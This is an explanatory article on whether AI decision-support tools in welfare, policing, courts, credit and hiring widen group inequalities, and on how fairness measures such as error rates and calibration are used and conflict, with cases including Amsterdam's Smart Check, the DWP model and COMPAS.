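# Whether AI decision-support tools reinforce social inequality, and how their effects on different groups are measured

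## What decision-support tools do and where disparity can arise

A decision-support tool is software that gives a decision-maker a score, ranking or recommendation about a person. Judges see such scores before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, employers to sort job applicants, lenders to decide who gets credit, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Because the results can affect who is jailed, treated, hired or given money, people have long disputed whether these tools widen existing gaps between social groups, narrow them or leave them unchanged.

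### From records to consequence

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a useful running example. The city built it to screen welfare applications, piloted it in 2023 and then dropped it. Outsiders can examine each stage of how it worked because the city gave its documents and code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

For each application, the software used 15 pieces of data on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness* (roughly, "worth investigating"), the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the tool in the Dutch public register of algorithms. Gender and ethnic background were not among them. Lighthouse Reports obtained another large European city's fraud score, which did use sensitive personal data, including people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they speak.

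A model is the formula that turns such records into a number. Amsterdam fitted its model to old cases, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The quantity a model learns to predict is its target. Amsterdam's target was this label, which came from earlier investigations and is not quite the same as fraud. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

The formula gave each new application a score, and any application above a threshold of 0.56 went forward for closer review. Statistics alone do not determine where to set the threshold. Lowering it catches more faulty applications but also flags more sound ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice normative rather than empirical in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts.

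After the tool flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, in a different department, decided whether to grant the benefit. Unflagged applications went through the ordinary process, where staff could still send them for investigation. Staff could therefore override the tool whether or not it flagged an application.

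The flag affected the applicant well before that last decision. Investigators could ask for bank statements, call the person in for meetings and visit the home, and Lighthouse Reports describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. The flag therefore harmed people who went through all this even if they then got the benefit.

### Which tools count

The simplest tools are points-based scores, which a clerk could work out by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, has nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers appear to have estimated each factor's weight with a standard regression, then rounded it to a whole number to make scoring easy. They also find that most risk tools in criminal justice still use older statistical methods like this, despite the talk of AI.

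A machine-learned model combines its inputs using patterns found in past cases, often in ways too complex to write on a card. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, uses one for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers the risky ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or learn that the model made the referral, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The tool dates from 2021 and was still running in spring 2026, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). By November the department was testing another model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review,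 with staff again making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no fixed list of inputs. A recruiter can paste in a job description and forty CVs and ask for the best ten, and any names, postcodes or employment gaps in the CVs go in too. Unless someone has trained the model further for this task, it also has no target in the sense above, because it was trained to continue text, not to predict who does well in the post.

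It is sometimes hard to tell whether a tool belongs in this discussion. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no breakdown. The reply does not rule out models that help choose whom the department checks. The Advances model does this, but it sends requests to a check before payment and not to fraud investigators, so the reply is consistent with everything above.

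### Errors, disparity and bias

A tool that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error. In Amsterdam, a false positive was an application that was flagged but turned out not to warrant investigation, and a false negative was one that warranted investigation but was not flagged. Which error harms the person depends on what the flag leads to. A fraud score harms people it wrongly flags, while a hospital score that gives access to extra care harms sick patients it fails to flag.

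A disparity is any measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the first version of Smart Check produced a large disparity, flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Bias is a disparity that comes from systematic error or from treating similar cases differently.

Interpreting a gap in how often a tool flags different groups requires knowing the base rate, the share of each group for whom the predicted thing is actually true. If more applications from one group need checking, even a very good tool will flag that group more often. Calculated from the published figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants. That could explain some of the gap in flags, though the gap in flags was wider than the gap in labels. The labels also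 came from the city's own investigations, so if caseworkers were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the base rates would reflect that bias.

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine such traits: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. The DWP treats nationality as outside the list, even though the Act defines race to include nationality. A trait left out of a tool's inputs can still affect its results, because other records can act as stand-ins, or proxies, for it. Amsterdam's designers knew that some of their 15 inputs might be proxies.

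### Three places to measure

Researchers can look for disparity in the tool's output, in the decisions people make once they have it, or in the outcomes for the people they decide about. People often cite studies of one as conclusive evidence about another.

Disparity can arise in a tool's output, in the decisions staff make from it, or in the effects of those decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for welfare, and a tool flags some of them for investigation. If it flags 100 from A and 200 from B, but the employee who checks the flags dismisses half of B's and none of A's, the output is unequal but 100 people in each group are investigated. If the tool flags 100 from each group and the employee dismisses 40 of the A cases but only 10 of the B cases, the output is equal but 60 people in A are investigated and 90 in B. Even if both stages are equal, with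 60 investigations in each group and a three-week delay for everyone, the effects can differ. If most A households have savings and most B households have none, more B applicants will miss their rent. An audit of the output or the decisions would not detect this.

The middle stage has its own sources of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), a paper on American anti-fraud work, distinguishes flaws in the model from the habits of the examiners who use it, such as relying too heavily on a risk score or favouring familiar patterns of fraud. Hiding the score from staff, as the DWP does, can guard against over-reliance on it but does little to stop them favouring familiar patterns.

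Real figures vary in the same way. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups over the year to March 2025. Each number below is a ratio to the comparison group, so 2 means twice as often. The last column is the other two multiplied together and is approximate.

| Group (compared with) | Flagged by the model | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused, per request |
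|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Aged 55 to 65 (aged 35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Couples' claims (single claims) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

For couples, the model's flags showed little disparity, but the refusals showed a large one. For claimants aged 55 to 65, the disparity was smaller in refusals than in flags because staff cleared so many of the flagged requests, although the people cleared had already gone through the check. Per request, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as everyone else to be flagged and refused, even though they appear to fare the same in the middle column.

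Flagged requests that staff approved had a median delay of one day, while requests that no fraud control had picked out were paid the same day. Claimants who were refused could ask again, and their main claim continued separately. The department considers this impact minimal, and for most people it may well be. However, the median doesn't show the longest waits, and the published figure is not broken down by group. Even if every delay lasted exactly one day, non-UK nationals would be delayed more than twice as often as UK nationals.

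Whether the 2.27 figure shows bias is disputed. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The DWP sees minimal concern of discrimination, though it calls the nationality figures inconsistent with each other and has promised to retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain, took no further action after the department showed it that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That evidence is classified, so nobody else can check it, and it would not rule out every proxy for nationality. The near-equal refusal rates support the department's view, but how strongly depends on whether staff refuse the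 right people, because the department treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct.

### Compared with what?

A disparity in a tool's output doesn't tell anyone whether to switch the tool off. That depends on what would take its place.

Amsterdam measured disparities in its caseworkers' decisions as well as in its Smart Check tool. Under the old process, women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated, and applicants with a foreign nationality seemed slightly less likely to be than Dutch applicants. The first version of Smart Check reversed the pattern for nationality, making people without Dutch citizenship 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. After adjusting the training data, the city reported in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Lighthouse Reports agreed that the adjusted model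 looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers on the test data.

The live pilot went less well. Women and Dutch nationals now had the higher share of wrongful flags. Because the model screened every incoming application, there was no longer a human-screened group to compare it with, and accounts of the pilot therefore differ. According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the tool produced fewer false positives than the old method, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but were hardly more likely to find anything. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its data and code, but neither account compares the model with caseworkers doing the same job in the same months.

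The DWP prefers to compare its model with a random sample, and by that measure the model is 2.9 times better at finding requests that staff go on to refuse. This is a fair test of efficiency, but it doesn't measure equality, since random checks would by design fall on all groups alike. The system that the model helped to replace also applied to all groups alike, because every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. That was slower for everyone and presumably hardest on people who find travel difficult. How much inequality is acceptable in exchange for a faster system depends partly on what the system achieves, and the gains here are small. Trendall reports about 7,000 refused requests and less than £5 million saved over three years.

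The same problem is harder in courts, because nobody can directly observe what risk a judge had in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions: how well a tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided judge, and what happens when a judge can use it. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a score can predict more accurately than judges in tests but change nothing in court because judges ignore it.

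### Two expectations

According to reporting republished by the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the tool could take bias out of the benefits system, while a critic saw "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using it on real people.

On the pessimistic view, a model fitted to past decisions can learn the errors and biases in them and apply these to every case, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects only the cases they handle. Presenting the result as a number makes it look neutral, and the staff who are supposed to catch mistakes may defer to it. Agencies also do not always check their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its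 own model for bias.

Optimists about decision-support tools point first to the flaws of the people the tools advise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied greatly between judges even though cases were assigned at random, as well as experiments in which judges showed bias against outsiders. A fixed formula at least gives the same answer each time it is applied to the same file. Evaluators can also run it on thousands of old applications, count the errors for each group, change something and count again, which they can't do with a caseworker. The Smart Check figures above exist only because Amsterdam allowed this kind of testing.

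That last advantage depends on access. The DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record, saying the details might help fraudsters. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, complains that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because it lacks usable data on claimants' race or sex.

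## Theory and simulation: how a tool can carry inequality forward

When an agency keeps its tool closed to outsiders, as the DWP largely does, researchers can still work out what such a tool would do under stated assumptions. Some use algebra, and others run a model on invented or historical data. Either method can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a disparity and which assumption the result depends on, but not whether a particular tool has the problem or how large it is, because that depends on whether the assumptions hold where the tool is used. Several well-known results reverse when a single assumption changes.

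### Targets that measure groups differently

A model can predict its target perfectly and still treat groups unequally if the target reflects what matters better for one group than for another. Suppose a hospital uses spending as a stand-in for need and gives the 200 places on an extra-care programme to the patients with the highest predicted spending. Groups A and B each contain 100 severely ill patients and 200 moderately ill ones. In A, annual spending is £10,000 on each severely ill patient and £6,000 on each moderately ill one. People in B get half as much care for the same illness, perhaps because they live further from a clinic, so spending on them is £5,000 and £3,000.

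The model predicts every patient's spending correctly, and all 200 places go to group A. A's severely ill patients get places first, followed by half of its moderately ill patients, whose care costs £6,000 each. Group B's severely ill patients get none, because their care costs only £5,000 each. If the hospital ranked patients by illness instead of predicted spending, each group would get 100 places. More data wouldn't help, because the predictions are already correct. A widely used American algorithm that predicted health costs had this kind of flaw.

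Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only whom the police arrested. If 30% of released defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and a third in the second, the recorded rates are 15% and 10%. A tool trained on those records will score the first group as riskier. Later arrests will seem to confirm the scores, because they reflect the same difference in policing.

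### Labels that come from human decisions

Sometimes the target is a human judgment, as when a firm trains a model to pick the applicants its managers used to pick. Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that bias in the decisions carries over to the model for some targets, as commonly expected, but reverses for others.

Their main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search. The officer notices things the database doesn't record, such as how a person behaves, and searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband seems high enough. A biased officer sets a lower threshold for searching Black pedestrians.

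Suppose 200 white and 200 Black pedestrians pass by. In each group 100 look nervous, of whom 40 carry contraband, and 100 look calm, of whom 10 do. The true rate is therefore 25% in both groups. The officer searches only the nervous white pedestrians but all the Black ones, and nobody records who looked nervous. An analyst who knows each person's race could train a model on the results in three ways:

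| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for white pedestrians | Score for Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer searched | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| The officer searched and found contraband | Everyone | 20% | 25% |
| The search found contraband | Only people searched | 40% | 25% |

A model that predicts searches copies the officer's bias. Predicting "searched and found" copies some of it too, because the ten calm white carriers count as innocent when nobody searches them. But a model trained only on completed searches rates Black pedestrians as the safer group, because the officer searched many calm Black people who had nothing on them, which lowered the success rate for that group. An unbiased officer who searched only nervous people would have produced a score of 40% for both groups.

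Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it also applies to hiring. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on the performance of those hired will rate Black applicants more highly.

They also simulated the effect with New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, to represent what an officer sees but doesn't record. They then treated some searches as if they had never happened, in patterns that imitated officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it predicted the results of searches, and more when it predicted either of the other two targets. Since the bias was simulated, these results aren't evidence of how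 New York's officers behaved.

The reversal happens only under certain conditions. Outcomes must be visible only for the people someone selected, a problem known as selective labels. The person selecting must use information missing from the records, and the bias must consist of applying different thresholds to different groups. Outcomes must also be recorded honestly, which isn't the case if an officer plants evidence or a manager marks down Black employees' work. Even when the reversal happens, a score that favours a group is not necessarily fair. In the example, 25% is correct for Black pedestrians, but 40% is too high for white ones.

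Amsterdam's Smart Check could have reversed some of its caseworkers' bias and copied the rest. If caseworkers had investigated non-Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing wrong, and the model would have rated such applicants as lower risk. If caseworkers had also judged these applicants more harshly, the model would have copied that bias. The share of each group labelled "investigation-worthy" can't separate the two effects.

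### Thin and noisy records

A score can be right on average for a group and still reveal little about the individuals in it. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 5%. In both group A and group B, half the applicants have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, so the average is 10%. A's credit files are long enough for the lender to tell the two kinds of applicant apart, so it approves the low-risk half. B's files are too short for that, so the lender estimates a 10% risk for everyone in B and approves nobody.

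The safe half of B is refused loans for lack of evidence that they are safe. With a cut-off of 12%, though, everyone in B would get a loan, including the risky half. Noise hurts a group mainly when its members have to stand out from the group's average to be approved.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this in the US mortgage market, using credit records for 50 million people. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether those people defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. They found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, measured by how well it separated people who later defaulted from people who didn't.

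The gap did not shrink much when Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight, or used machine learning on hundreds of features. Differences in the files themselves, such as having few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was in files with no defaults. They attribute that portion partly to differences in how defaults get reported and partly to some groups' defaults being harder to predict.

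To estimate the effect of the noise, they built a model of a mortgage lender and simulated giving everyone equally precise scores without changing their actual risk. The gaps in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the rise in approvals for minority applicants came from approving people who had been rejected even though lending to them would have been worthwhile. The accuracy gap is the firmer finding because it comes fairly directly from the records. The estimate that approval gaps would shrink by half depends on a simulated lender that can only approve or refuse, whereas a real lender can also charge a higher interest rate.

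Noise can also sustain itself. Someone whom lenders refuse builds up less credit history, which makes the next score less precise as well.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

An example shows how much of a trait's influence can remain through proxies after the trait is deleted. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 90% of A lives in the north of a city and 90% of B in the south. The tool predicts an outcome that is recorded for 10% of A and 20% of B.

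A model that uses each person's group as an input gives average scores of 10% for A and 20% for B. If an analyst removes group and leaves only neighbourhood, the model scores northerners at 11% and southerners at 19%. The average is then 11.8% for A and 18.2% for B, so nearly two thirds of the gap remains. Adding more inputs that differ between the groups would restore more of it. Although the average gap narrows, the few members of A who live in the south now get a score of 19% instead of 10%.

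Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to postcode and age as inputs of this kind in American courts. Risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Age may well also help to predict reoffending, so a court can't treat it as only a proxy for race.

Deleting a trait from a model can harm the group it is meant to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that treating women like men can overstate how likely women are to reoffend. Blattner and Nelson, by contrast, found that including each person's group in the model added little precision in the mortgage data.

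A proxy passes on whatever the training data contain, including bias reversal. If the other inputs reveal race perfectly, a model without race gives the same scores as a model with it. When they reveal it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that bias in the data can end up favoring either group. Suppose a biased officer carries out extra searches of Black pedestrians in a mostly white area. Many of these searches find nothing, which lowers the score for everyone in that area, and most of the people who benefit are white.

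### Feedback from decisions to data

So far the data have stayed fixed. In practice, a tool's recommendations often affect which records exist the next time someone trains it.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime. Past records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, because police used to patrol North more. Each month the force sends out ten patrols, and each patrol finds four crimes wherever it goes.

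If the force divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, six go to North and find 24 crimes, while four go to South and find 16. The totals are now 84 and 56, still a split of 60% to 40%. The split stays the same every month, so the force can never learn from its records that the districts are equal. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the totals are 100 and 40 after one month and 540 and 40 after a year. North then appears to have 93% of the crime. Whether the disparity persists or grows therefore depends on how the force uses its records.

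Human review could interrupt such a loop only if reviewers depart from the tool's advice. In an experiment on hiring, people largely followed biased recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

#### The Oakland simulation

The best-known simulation of feedback in policing is in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). It uses an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur. The algorithm forecasts the next day's crime in each part of a city from the time and place of recently recorded crimes.

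For comparison, they estimated crime without police data by combining a national survey of drug use with a simulated population matching Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. They then added a feedback loop, raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the new total back into it. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for the rest of the city kept widening.

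Unequal records are enough to produce the doubled targeting rate, even without feedback. The widening gap depends on the assumed 20% figure. PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021), an American newsroom, also notes that the study used none of the company's predictions. The simulation is therefore good evidence about what happens when someone runs this algorithm on drug records, but weaker evidence about what PredPol's customers experienced.

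#### When the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem mathematically as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in districts A and B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district, and return the ball. If they find a crime, they also add another ball of the same colour.

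When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix. An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will usually end up near 60% red, much like the proportional patrols above. If the rates differ at all, even if they are 10% and 11%, the police eventually spend all their time in the district with more crime.

This can take a very long time, though. For two districts that start with equal records, a rough calculation from the urn's rules suggests that the records would have to grow more than a billionfold before 90% of patrols went to the 11% district. The process is much faster when the rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing 1% of the records each round. Within 1,000 simulated days,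 all the police were in the first district, which had 56.7% of the two districts' crime.

Crimes that residents report slow the feedback loop, because reports come in whether or not police are nearby. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports don't remove the distortion completely, but the remaining error can be small. If reports count as much as crimes that police discover, their formula puts the first Oakland district's share of patrols at about 60%, compared with the correct 57%. In their simulations, PredPol's algorithm did worse than the urn model and seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

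They also found a way to correct the urn model. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the analyst discards 90% of the crimes police discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This works as long as discoveries and reports reflect true crime rates. If residents of one district trust the police less and rarely call them, the reports are biased too, and the correction may fail.

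#### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines real arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice was random, and officers didn't know which kind they had. Each map marked the 20 small areas with the highest predicted risk of burglary, car theft or theft from cars.

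The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day. Total arrests didn't rise either. Inside the marked areas, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had picked areas with more crime. Arrests per crime in those areas were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

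The trial has an important advantage over the simulations, since it involved real officers and arrests. But it compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The Markup describes the work as research by PredPol's founders.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The two kinds of day were mixed together, and the algorithm and the analysts presumably drew on the same growing body of records, so a distortion that built up over months would affect both and not show up as a difference between them. The algorithm used crimes that victims mostly report themselves, and the urn model predicts a weaker loop for such crimes.

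The Los Angeles and Oakland results are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism about tools that use data on arrests, or on crimes where police have more discretion. Patrols can also be distributed unequally without a feedback loop. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol directed police to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

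### New preferences from a few early results

Feedback can create a disparity even when the records start out equal. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske showed this in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, using simulated decision-makers and an online experiment on 1,310 people. Players recommended people for jobs in a fictional city. Each time, they chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learned whether the hire succeeded. They did not know that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

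Players see results only for the people they choose. If the first Tufa doctor does well, a player has little reason to try an Aima. If a Weki fails as a doctor, a player may also avoid choosing Wekis as vets, because the jobs seem alike. Both the simulated decision-makers and the human players ended up sorting the groups into different kinds of work. The sorting doesn't lower their scores, because every group is equally good, so they see no reason in the results to reconsider.

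In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models. They measured how unevenly each group was spread across four classes of job, on a scale from 0 (a perfectly even spread) to 2 (each group confined to one class). Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because 40 hires are too few to come out exactly even. People scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

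The preferences varied from run to run about as much as they did among people, which suggests they came from early luck in the game and not from associations with the invented names. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones, even though they do better on a standard test of social bias. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

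The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, GPT-4o's choices came close to random, presumably because frequent failures led it to try other groups. In a version about resettling refugees, most models relied less on ethnicity when they also knew each person's age and education. Asking the models to be fair helped only somewhat, but a bonus for varied hiring brought almost all of them below the score for random choices.

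Real employers usually know far more about applicants than which group they belong to, and they may wait months to learn whether someone was a good hire. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot once gives it no hiring results to learn from. The risk is greater for a system that keeps a memory of past hires and acts on it. Separate copies of such a system might learn to favour different applicants, so someone rejected by one could still do well with another. A different result is less likely when employers all use the same fixed tool, and Stanford University (2026) reports signs that some applicants to firms sharing a vendor were rejected repeatedly.

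## Measures of group disparity and why they conflict

Each of the mechanisms above can create a gap between groups. The measure an auditor uses affects how large the gap looks and sometimes which group appears worse off.

### Selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom a tool picks. An auditor can work it out without knowing whether the picks were right, which suits regulators, who often see whom a firm recommended but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The impact ratio answers the question most applicants would ask first, whether people like them get through much less often than others:

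impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to decide which hiring gaps deserve a closer look, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Small samples can produce low ratios by luck, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of one vendor's screening software, combine the rule with a two-sample z-test:

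z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. With 40 applicants of each sex, z is about 1.4, so luck could easily explain the gap. With 400 of each it is 4.3, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The reverse can also happen. Across all jobs, the software that Bommasani and colleagues studied recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black ones. With more than three million applicants, chance can't account for that difference, but the ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths line. (US guidelines apply the test job by job, not to a vendor's whole business.)

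The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If a fraud check clears 95% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio for being cleared is 0.95, which looks harmless, but people in the second group are stopped twice as often. The DWP's ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is based on how often requests were flagged. If the model flags only a small share of requests, a ratio based on how often they went unflagged would make the same gap look much smaller.

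### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates do not account for differences in base rates. To account for them, an auditor needs to know the outcomes and count the people the tool flagged correctly (true positives, TP), flagged wrongly (false positives, FP), correctly did not flag (true negatives, TN) and wrongly did not flag (false negatives, FN).

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Who cares most |
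|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Of the people for whom the outcome is not true, what share does the tool flag? | A defendant who would not reoffend |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Of the people for whom it is true, what share does the tool miss? | A sick patient who needs the extra care |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP ÷ (FP + TP) | Of the people flagged, what share is flagged wrongly? | A caseworker deciding how far to trust a flag |
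| Calibration | At every score, the outcome is equally common in each group | Does a score mean the same thing for everyone? | An official who applies one threshold to all |

The algebra below also uses the complements of two of these measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR, the share of true cases the tool flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 1 − FDR, the share of flags that are correct. Researchers call equal PPV across groups predictive parity.

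A tool can be calibrated without achieving predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a tool flags people at two scores, 60% and 90%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If 80 of the 100 people flagged in group A have the lower score, 66% of A's flags will be right. If 80 of the 100 people flagged in group B have the higher score, 84% of B's flags will be right.

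### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received before trial in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats anything above 4, which the company labels medium or high, as a flag. These are its counts, with the rates that follow from them:

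| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, answered that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. Other critics of ProPublica said that COMPAS was also calibrated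 by race. Chouldechova checked these claims on the same data and found that both sides had their facts right. The score was approximately calibrated, it met predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and every stricter one, and its error rates were unequal throughout.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap widened when only high scores counted, with the false positive rate for Black defendants reaching three times the white rate. It also argues that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black one, but ProPublica's own counts show the opposite (59% for white defendants, 63% for Black defendants). The mistake comes from misreading the likelihood ratio (TPR ÷ FPR), which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. That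 ratio measures how much a flag should raise the odds of reoffending, and the odds for Black defendants were higher to begin with.

A better argument was that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than were rearrested (59% versus 51%) and fewer white defendants than were rearrested (35% versus 39%). But an unbiased score can also produce this pattern. When a score is weak, most people's scores are close to their group's average, so a threshold between the two groups' averages will flag most of one group and few of the other.

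ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants of the same sex and age band who had similar records and the same later outcome. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. COMPAS doesn't use race, so the remaining gap presumably came from its other questions, or from differences in age and record that the regression measured too coarsely.

People still confuse the two rates at the centre of the dispute, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. In a later reply to the company, ProPublica describes 45% of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified, but 45% is the false positive rate. The false discovery rate, which is the share of those with higher-risk scores who were misclassified, is 37%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate in words that describe the false discovery rate.

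### The equation behind both claims

A single equation connects the measures that each side relied on. Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN true cases, and the tool catches TPR × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags is right, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is not true gives the false positive rate:

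FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

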